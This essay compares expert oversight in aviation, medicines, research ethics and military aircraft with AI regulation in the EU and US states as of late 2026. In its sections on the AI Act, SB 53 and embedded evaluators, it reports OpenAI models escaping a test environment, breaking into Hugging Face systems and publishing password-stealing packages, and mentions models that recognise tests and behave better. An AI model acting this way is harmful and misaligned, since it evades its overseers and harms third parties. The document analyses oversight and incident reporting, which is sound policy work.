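An aircraft's designers usually know more about it than any official does. For more than 50 years, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has therefore let selected employees of the manufacturers confirm on its behalf that designs meet its rules. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification work on their own aircraft, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff wrote it after two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

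In both crashes, a faulty sensor misreported the angle at which the wings met the air, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor. Boeing had also got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots did not know it existed.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing, but by November 2016 Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers as delegates and deal with them directly. Under a system it fully adopted in 2009, Boeing chose the delegates, about 1,500 of them, and its managers handled most of their contact with the agency. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that delegates once knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone. In 2012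 a Boeing employee co-chaired a committee whose recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation.

Four delegates knew of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House Committee found no evidence that any of the four delegates told the FAA about the test, and no rule specifically required them to. Another delegate asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but his colleagues largely dismissed the question. In Boeing's 2016 survey of its delegates, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

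The FAA had too few experts of its own to make up for this. In 2019, international reviewers counted 45 people in the office that oversaw Boeing, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. Each engineer had about 62 delegates to oversee. In 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general had found that the FAA's checks on delegated work often turned up paperwork errors rather than problems that could cause an accident. The reviewers thought FAA specialists with full knowledge of MCAS would probably have seen that it could overpower the aircraft's other controls.

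Yet some FAA experts did know about the change that made MCAS more dangerous. In March 2016 Boeing gave the software more power to move the tail. FAA test pilots learned of this because it affected their test flights, but they did not tell the officials responsible for pilot training. Those officials had agreed, within hours of Boeing's decision, to remove MCAS from the manual. In disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection, FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing. In an FAA survey completed in 2020, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons".

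The House Committee's staff called all this regulatory capture. The term fits the overruled specialists fairly well. It also fits a 2013 plan by Boeing employees to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, since calling it a new function might have meant more certification work and pilot training. It doesn't fit the shortage of engineers or the test pilots, who apparently just failed to pass on what they knew.

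The long-run safety record makes it hard to condemn delegation altogether. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, with at least ten million flights a year, and the FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per passenger had fallen by 95 per cent in two decades. Delegation was widespread throughout that time. These figures exclude the MAX crashes, because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian. Pilots, air traffic controllers and accident investigators also deserve much of the credit for the American record. The run of safe years ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, although aircraft certification was not the main problem.

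Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff accepted this and took it as proof that the system needed repair. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs.

### Medicines

Frances Kelsey is a well-known example of an expert official preventing a disaster. She had a medical degree and a doctorate in pharmacology, and in 1960 she joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had only a few full-time medical officers, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). A month later she received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe since 1957. She later guessed that her colleagues gave the application to a newcomer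 because they expected no trouble from a sleeping pill, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping Watch*.

The law then gave the FDA 60 days to reject a drug if it was not satisfied that the drug was safe, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Kelsey did not yet know that thalidomide harmed unborn children, but she and her colleagues saw that the company's data were seriously deficient and asked for more. Each time they judged the application incomplete, the 60 days started again. The company had five tons of the drug in American warehouses and pressed for approval. Meanwhile, Kelsey searched the medical literature and learned of serious side effects among European patients (Warsh, 2018). These were signs of nerve damage, which led her to ask whether the drug was safe in pregnancy. In late 1961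 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the following March.

Thalidomide caused serious deformities in thousands of children in Canada, Britain and West Germany, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Woman Who Stood Between America and Epidemic Birth Defects*. Britain and West Germany did not then require official safety approval for new drugs. Canada had a regulator that reviewed new drugs, but it let the same company sell thalidomide in 1961, so the legal power to refuse a drug was not enough without officials willing to use it.

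Hibbard later wanted AI designers to bear the burden of proof in the same way. Kelsey needed enough training to recognise that thalidomide's makers had not shown it to be safe, but she did not have to discover the fault in the drug or know more chemistry than they did. Warsh adds that popular accounts of a woman alone against a powerful company often leave out the team she belonged to, which was applying new professional standards. That makes her case more useful to other agencies, since they can train a team and adopt standards but cannot rely on finding one exceptional person.

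Reviewers also couldn't stop companies from giving unapproved drugs to doctors for testing, because the law allowed it. This company had distributed more than two million thalidomide tablets in the United States that way. The FDA identified 17 American births with thalidomide injuries and traced some of them to those tablets. In 1962 Congress tightened the rules on drug trials, ended automatic approval and required companies to show that their drugs worked.

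Delay became the main complaint against the FDA. By the late 1980s a new drug typically waited more than two years for a decision, and people with AIDS protested that they were dying in the meantime. In 1992 Congress allowed the agency to charge companies for its reviews and hire more scientists with the money, in return for meeting deadlines. The typical wait fell to about a year.

Such fees now pay for most of the FDA's work on new drugs. They create a risk of capture, but the clearest evidence of harm concerns the deadlines. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated the same year that faster approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that the drugs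 later withdrawn as unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. If both studies are right, paying for more reviewers was well worth it, but hurried reviewers let some dangerous drugs through. The risk from hurried reviews is a reason to watch the NRC's new 18-month limit, especially if several applications arrive together.

The FDA's managers sometimes overrule its specialists, as the FAA's managers did. In 2021 the agency approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, despite objections from its statisticians. None of the 11 outside experts advising on the drug had accepted the drug's main trial as sufficient evidence that it worked. The manufacturer stopped selling it in 2024.

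### Research ethics boards

Yampolskiy and Fox modeled their AI review boards on research ethics boards. The American boards grew out of a law that Congress passed in 1974, after the press revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. Federal rules set the general standards, and each institution usually runs its own board. A board needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. Most of the rest are researchers, so these boards have more specialist knowledge than almost any government office.

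That knowledge did not prevent the death of Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old who inhaled a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001. Reports from the 1950s had linked the chemical to lung damage, but neither the researcher nor the board had found them. Kelsey, by contrast, had protected patients partly by reading the literature. Federal investigators found that the Hopkins board did not discuss most proposals individually at its meetings, and suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days.

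The government had ordered similar suspensions at other universities in the years before. Universities responded by hiring administrators, lengthening consent forms and keeping fuller records, all of which federal inspectors could easily check.

A 2006 paper by Lee Green and colleagues describes their efforts to get one observational study approved at 43 clinics for American veterans. One board exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the approvals. All the boards applied the same federal rules, so most of the difference must have come from how their members understood those rules and how cautious they were.

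In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed the research on American boards. They found similar variation in many studies, but no study that measured how well the boards protected participants. Boards may still prevent a good deal of harm, partly because researchers don't propose experiments they know a board would refuse. Nobody knows how much, so the boards can't learn from their results which of their demands are useful.

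Since 2020, federal rules have generally required studies at several American sites to use a single board. This saves a lot of work and prevents contradictory decisions about the same study, but it does not show which of the 43 boards was right. AI boards would probably have the same trouble telling which decision was right, given how much Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed.

### Military aircraft

Some regulators ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Preparing one should force engineers to think through what could go wrong. The British Ministry of Defence had a safety case for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft when one, XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board.

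Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In a later speech to engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he said the design had allowed fuel to reach 400-degree pipes since modifications that began in the 1960s. Crews had reported leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had grown used to them.

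The safety case was the best chance to catch this. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2005, and a team at the ministry carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review's summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". These organisations employed plenty of aircraft engineers, but they assumed from the start that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe, and so looked for ways to document that.

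About 40 per cent of the risks in the safety case had no proper remedy when the ministry accepted it, including the one that destroyed XV230. According to Haddon-Cave, the contractor handed the case over during a PowerPoint session. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the compartment where the fire started. None of the people who flew or maintained Nimrods at their base in Scotland had helped write it, and very few knew it existed.

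Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. They were enormously long, partly to justify the consultants' invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked the process used to produce a case, not whether its argument was sound. He pointed out that a rail crash inquiry had heard much the same some years earlier from a former railway inspector, who said that auditors tended "to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. The inspector thought this might be because they lacked skill, or because they believed that nobody wanted more than a compliance check. Better-qualified auditors would solve only the lack of skill.

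Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable and wanted the ministry to keep them. He proposed calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of assuming safety. He wanted the ministry and the armed services to write short ones themselves, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. In a statement that December, he noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new independent authority for military airworthiness. His proposals rest on a thorough investigation of what went wrong, but it could not show whether they would work.

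### Comparing the five fields

| Field | Who wrote the rules | Who did the checking | What they mainly checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Congress and an expert commission | Engineers and scientists employed by the regulator | Designs, then equipment at the plant | Minor health effects from the worst accident; very few new reactors |
| Aviation | The FAA, with advice from industry | FAA engineers and many more company employees | Compliance with written standards | Very few deaths on American airlines; 346 in two MAX crashes abroad |
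| Medicines | Congress and the FDA | Doctors, pharmacologists and statisticians | The company's evidence | Thalidomide kept off sale; long delays until the 1990s |
| Research ethics | The federal government | Mostly researchers, with some lay members | Study plans and consent forms | Inconsistent decisions; nobody has measured the protection |
| Military aircraft | The Ministry of Defence | Ministry staff and contractors | Whether the safety case was complete | 14 deaths from a danger the safety case had left open |

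A lack of experts was clearly part of the problem at the FAA, where two dozen engineers could not follow what 1,500 delegates were doing. The Hopkins board and the team behind the Nimrod safety case had plenty of qualified people, but the board also needed someone who knew the old research on one chemical, and the Nimrod team needed the mechanics who dealt with the leaks. An AI agency could make the same mistake by hiring excellent machine learning researchers and nobody who has seen how a company's customers use its models.

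Most of the other failures occurred even though the staff had enough expertise. AEC scientists worked for an agency that had to promote what it regulated. Boeing's delegates understood MCAS but answered to Boeing, and managers could overrule FAA specialists who raised objections. The AEC's problem eased when Congress changed the agency's duties, which suggests that a legislature can sometimes fix such a problem without finding new experts.

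In the successful cases, Kelsey and the resident inspectors worked for the public, not for the company they were checking, and they looked at test data or working equipment as well as the company's description of it. Kelsey could also hold up a drug without first proving it dangerous, and her superiors let her. Her case supports the competence condition's modest demand on a review board, but she was skilled enough to see what was missing from the thalidomide application. A clerk with a checklist might well have approved the drug, since the application had arrived with data attached.

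Delegating to company employees worked best when the FAA chose them, talked to them and could end their careers. An understaffed AI regulator might copy that older arrangement. It would also have to make sure delegates could report a danger without going through their managers.

### Limits of the comparison

These five histories are not a fair sample of regulation. Investigators write reports about crashes and journalists write about heroes, but hardly anyone writes about an ordinary year in which inspectors found a worn valve and the plant replaced it. Famous cases therefore make regulators look both more disastrous and more heroic than they usually are.

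It is also hard to know what would have happened without regulation. Thalidomide is unusual because other countries sold the drug while the United States did not. No comparable country ran a large airline industry or a fleet of reactors without a safety regulator, so nobody knows how many accidents the FAA or the NRC has prevented. The downsides of regulation are almost as hard to estimate. An unbuilt reactor might have replaced a coal plant and saved lives, or it might have lost money and closed early.

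Most of these fields also had the broad agreement about safety that 1a3orn found missing in AI, and officials could usually count the harm. Aviation officials know how many flights there are and how many passengers die, and in an airline industry with ten million flights a year, even a small risk soon shows up in the data. AI developers release far fewer frontier models. If 30 releases in a row caused no catastrophe, statisticians still could not rule out, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, a risk as high as 9 per cent that any given release would cause one. Regulators can, however, count some of the everyday harms of AI, such as medical errors or fraud, and for those the comparison with drugs and aircraft is much closer.

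Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes. Governments grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second accident, and Boeing then redesigned the software. Many AI failures will also have a limited number of victims and leave time to correct the fault. The comparison does not hold for the accident Yudkowsky feared, because an AI that had escaped human control might leave nobody able to shut it down.

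## What AI laws require so far and who checks it

In the United States, nobody may sell a new medicine or run a power reactor without a regulator's approval. In 2023, 1a3orn wrote stories in which AI researchers had to wait for similar permission from an agency to release a model or use computing power. By December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States required such a permit. China came closer. Since 2023, its internet regulator has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering chatbots to the public, although the regulator's main concern is political content.

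European and American rules instead require the largest developers to write a plan for preventing a catastrophe, follow that plan, and report serious accidents. These are mostly management-based rules, the hardest kind for inspectors to check.

| Instrument | What it asks of developers | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
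| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents | The state's emergency office and attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | An office in the state's financial regulator | Begins January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly independent audit | Private auditors, the emergency agency and the attorney general | Main duties begin January 2028 |
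| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing compulsory for developers | A state agency, which vets auditors | Auditor criteria due by January 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | Whoever the company hires | Voluntary |

### The European Union

The European Commission first drafted the AI Act for products with a specific purpose, such as software that screens job applicants. Legislators added a section on general-purpose models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must report serious incidents, guard the model against theft and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce any serious risks, but the act does not define how much risk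 is acceptable.

Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent academics and other experts chaired the drafting, took comments from nearly a thousand participants and held separate workshops with the developers. A developer that signs the code writes a safety framework and then gives the AI Office a report on each new model. In the report, the developer has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. Signatories must normally also bring in independent evaluators.

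OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty. The code is voluntary, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the Commission has offered signatories "increased trust" and will focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the code.

An official who reads one of these reports has to know whether the developer's tests could have revealed the danger. If a model failed to help with a pathogen, for example, the testers may have asked it badly. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. It can also tell the developer to restrict or withdraw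 a model. No official in the American states covered here has an express power of that kind. In the EU, however, a developer can release a model before the Commission examines it, so the Commission has to find any fault after the public has the product.

Read literally, the act's definition of a serious incident probably leaves out one of the most alarming AI incidents so far. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers usually take "property" here to mean physical objects. LawAI explains that legislators wrote this definition for finished products and did not adapt it when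 they added the rules for models.

The Commission noticed the gap, and its guidelines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches. The code does too, but neither document binds a court. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded a registry of software written in the Ruby language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and keys. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

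A second gap is that the act covers models that a company has put on the European market, while the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. LawAI thinks the duty to report was more clearly triggered by the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, during the incident. If only internal models had taken part, OpenAI might have had no duty to tell anyone. Yudkowsky's complaint about legislators is fair in this case, although the officials applying the law saw the mistake and repaired some of it.

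### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harm and to undergo outside audits. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, drew on their report for SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It places the most requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

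Such a developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, follow that framework, and publish a report with each new model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The state can enforce this law with fairly ordinary staff, because a lawyer can check whether a company followed its framework without being able to judge whether the framework was any good. But the company writes the framework itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

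The law requires even less of the official who receives incident reports. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" count only if someone has already suffered physical harm or there has been huge damage. A developer whose model has been stolen by a foreign state need not report the theft unless it causes death or injury. A report needs only four items, which any clerk could check for: when the incident happened, why it counts as one, whether the company was using the model internally, and a "short and plain" account of events. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't let the emergency office order a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

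Newsom has since ordered state agencies to recommend a wider definition that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face attack. LawAI proposes that developers report certain events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. It also wants the emergency office to be able to add categories of events by regulation, take testimony and examine the systems with outside experts. The office would then investigate reports rather than just collect them, so it would need different staff.

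New York's legislature at first went further than California's. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule was about results, and someone would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after the legislature agreed to bring it close to California's text, which removed the ban. However, New York did create a dedicated office, inside the department that supervises banks and insurers, to assess developers and publish an annual report. Of the three states, New York has therefore come closest to setting up a specialised regulator.

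Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The law will require an independent audit every year, whereas New York requires only one, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Auditors will check whether the company has complied with its own framework. The full report will go to the emergency management agency and the attorney general, and the public will see a redacted summary, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. From January 2027, a year before the audits begin, the law will also forbid companies to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

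Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million per violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.015 per cent of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million. The threat of embarrassment may matter more than either fine. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20 per cent of the American population but 40 per cent of the country's AI market, so a company would find it awkward to publish a framework for them and ignore it elsewhere.

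### The federal government

Congress has passed no comparable law. An order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before their release. Newsday reported that developers' participation is voluntary. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order is the closest the United States has come to checking models before release. Three months after the signing, the administration had still not published the framework for these reviews, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the president asking him to release it. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what the reviewers look for or how they respond to what they find.

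The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is public and one page long. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Each company is supposed to monitor its models, have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check the monitoring, and report the results to an independent committee of its board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint the auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies will develop standards together.

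On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors could therefore start work a month before there is a standard to audit against. This may do no harm, since a good auditor could help write the standard, but it means the companies and the auditors they pay will jointly decide what passing requires.

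The administration has meanwhile opposed similar rules in the states. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a bill by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia was "unfixable". The bill, which would have required safety plans and incident reports, died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The leading proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Her new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement, according to Politico (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy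 Roundup*). Democrats will control both houses from January, but at a panel on 1 December neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, a privacy campaigner who wants a strong federal law, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive one within a year.

### Which companies supported the rules

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic first asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The next year Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to let companies meet California's requirements by complying with European or federal rules. Both companies supported the final New York law and testified for SB 315 in Illinois. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reported that industry lobbyists had encouraged the states to adopt matching laws, which would create a national standard without Congress.

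These companies already published safety frameworks, so the laws largely made their existing practice compulsory. That fits the self-interested motive a former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues, but it isn't enough to show capture. The yearly audit in Illinois was a new burden, and the two companies accepted it. However, Anthropic was among those whose concerns led to amendments on auditors' qualifications, the audit's content and trade secret protection, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The state's emergency agency and a safety group called Secure AI also asked for changes. Finding out whether Anthropic weakened the audit would require comparing the drafts.

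Trade associations were more hostile. TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That objection is hard to answer because there is no agreed test of catastrophic risk. The American Innovators Network told Illinois senators that start-ups with no lawyers could not afford audits. This objection is weak because the bill exempted any company with less than $500 million in revenue.

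Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped to write Trump's AI plan, opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53. He told Wiblin that early rules could lock a country into the wrong problem, the wrong tools or institutions that AI companies had captured. For example, he expected computing thresholds to age badly. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations already shows signs of this. LawAI could not establish whether the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had exceeded it, and expects better algorithms to produce smaller models more capable than today's best.

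### Three ways to borrow expertise

Governments struggle to hire AI researchers, so much of the current debate is about using experts who work for someone else. Auditors, safety cases and embedded evaluators are all ways of doing this, but they divide control differently.

| Arrangement | Who pays for the checking | Who chooses the checker | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit in Illinois | The developer | The developer | Only the developer |
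| Regulatory market | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The private regulator, if the state gives it that power |
| Safety case under a licensing law | The state, or developers through fees | The state | The regulator |
| Embedded evaluators promised in 2026 | No law settles it | The developer | Only the developer |

#### Auditors and regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets*, legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments license private regulators. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed it. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to meet the target.

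The government would need fewer experts, because it would measure results instead of reading designs. This should work for common harms, such as medical errors by a chatbot. It would work badly for catastrophes, which are too rare to show whether a private regulator is good or just lucky. The government would then have to judge the regulator's methods, and it would need more experts to do that.

California came close to trying a weaker form of this. An early version of SB 813 let the attorney general designate private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, the court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. Developers would therefore have had a good reason to seek a certificate, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. A later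 version proposed a state commission to write standards for auditors, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Legislators dropped both ideas. Under the law Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have shown they can assess AI risks. No developer has to hire one, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The fact that an audit took place will be relevant in a lawsuit but won't settle it. An auditor may take money from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

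That condition stops the crudest kind of bribery, but a company can still hire a different auditor next year, which created the incentive that corrupted the pollution audits in Gujarat. The Government Operations Agency, a general administrative department, can suspend an auditor over a conflict of interest or for incompetence, but it has to recognise incompetence first. It must also decide whether an auditor's staff have "sufficient technical expertise". The law requires it to consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the state will probably learn how to judge auditors partly from the firms those auditors will audit. Requiring engineers from rival companies is a sensible precaution, though the rivals may all want easy audits.

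The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor founded with money from eBay, supported both bills (Omidyar Network (2026)). An earlier version of AB 1405 would have let members of the public report an auditor's misconduct. The agency expected that version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The upper figure equals the entire budget of the federal testing institute. Private auditing reduces what a state has to spend on its own experts, but the state still has to pay for oversight of the auditors.

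It is also unclear who will do the audits. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, said that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could perform them. Accountants are good at checking whether a company held the meetings and ran the tests it promised, but they would need other people to tell them whether a model had recognised a test and behaved better than usual.

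Fiefia said in December that Utah was considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replied that legislators should first define what an audit measures, and suggested using international standards bodies. The two problems make each other worse, because without an agreed measure it is hard to prove that an auditor was too lenient with a client.

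#### Safety cases

No American law requires an AI developer to submit a safety case for a regulator's approval. The model reports in the European code are similar to safety cases because they have to justify the risks a developer accepts, but the developer can release the model without the AI Office's agreement.

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer might make that its model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model could cause one but can be trusted not to, or that a trustworthy AI has judged it safe. They expected developers to rely more on the later arguments as systems became more powerful.

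The first argument is the easiest to check, because an official can ask outside biologists or hackers to try the model. But developers are becoming unable to make this argument. In May 2026 Scott Wisor of Secure AI told Illinois senators that three leading companies had found their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. The developer of such a model has to argue that its safeguards hold, and the reviewer needs people who can attack them. To assess a claim that a model is trustworthy, the reviewer would have to know whether good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour elsewhere, and researchers do not yet agree on how to establish that.

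Putting the burden of proof on developers would help an understaffed regulator, as it helped Frances Kelsey with thalidomide, because officials could refuse a safety case by pointing to a missing step. But if nobody knows how to prove that a powerful AI is trustworthy, an honest regulator would refuse every application, and requiring a safety case would amount to a ban. Legislators who did not want a ban would press the regulator to accept weaker cases. Developers might then learn which phrases and tests got earlier cases accepted and reuse them, until the cases resembled the one for the Nimrod.

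Outside review has been tried once, on a small scale. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotaging the company's work, along with a review of the report by the evaluation organisation METR. METR broadly accepted the conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning. Public criticism like this is useful even when the reviewer accepts the conclusion. But Anthropic invited the review voluntarily, and a company with a weaker case might not.

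#### Embedded evaluators

In a September 2026 essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Hibbard had proposed in 2003 that inspectors work inside design teams, and nuclear plants have had embedded inspectors since 1978.

An evaluator inside a company could see what laws based on published documents miss. OpenAI's internal model would not have appeared in a report on a new release, but someone with continuing access to the company could have asked what the model was doing. Evaluators could also talk to engineers before the company's lawyers settled on an official account. They would need to be at least as skilled as auditors and know which questions to ask without a checklist.

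Nuclear inspectors work for the government and have a legal right to be at the plant, whereas AI companies can decide which evaluators to admit and can withdraw their access. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back, or to be offered a job, has reason to soften criticism. METR avoids one source of pressure by declining payment from companies for its evaluations, but it still depends on them for access to models. A company could also limit what evaluators may publish, leaving outsiders knowing only that an evaluation took place.

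A statute could fix some of this by giving evaluators a right of access, paying them from a levy and moving them between companies every few years. It could also let them report directly to an official with the power to delay a release. That official would have to decide quickly whether a worried evaluator was right, so the government would need fewer experts but would still need some.

### Whether weak rules do any good

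Most supporters of these laws admit the laws are modest. Jon Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania called transparency, testing and audits "foundational safeguards" and said nobody should treat them as the upper limit of accountability. The case for such rules depends on what other people can do with the resulting documents.

If a company has published a safety framework, an engineer who thinks the company is cutting corners can point to the promise it broke. Without such a promise, she has little to report. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and Illinois will require large developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel. Lawyers for an injured person could also use the framework as evidence that the company knew of a risk and how to reduce it.

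In February 2026 the Midas Project, an outside watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, but conceded that its wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project could make the accusation only because OpenAI had published a framework and the law required the company to follow it. But the dispute was over the framework's wording, and settling it would not have shown whether the model was safe.

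If companies report every escape from a test environment, a regulator can see a pattern in incidents that each company would treat as one-offs, and can warn the others. LawAI suggests encouraging incident reports by protecting companies that make them from penalties, as aviation authorities do. In California, by contrast, developers currently send the state's emergency office summaries of whatever risk assessments they have done on internal models, so a company can limit what the state learns by assessing less.

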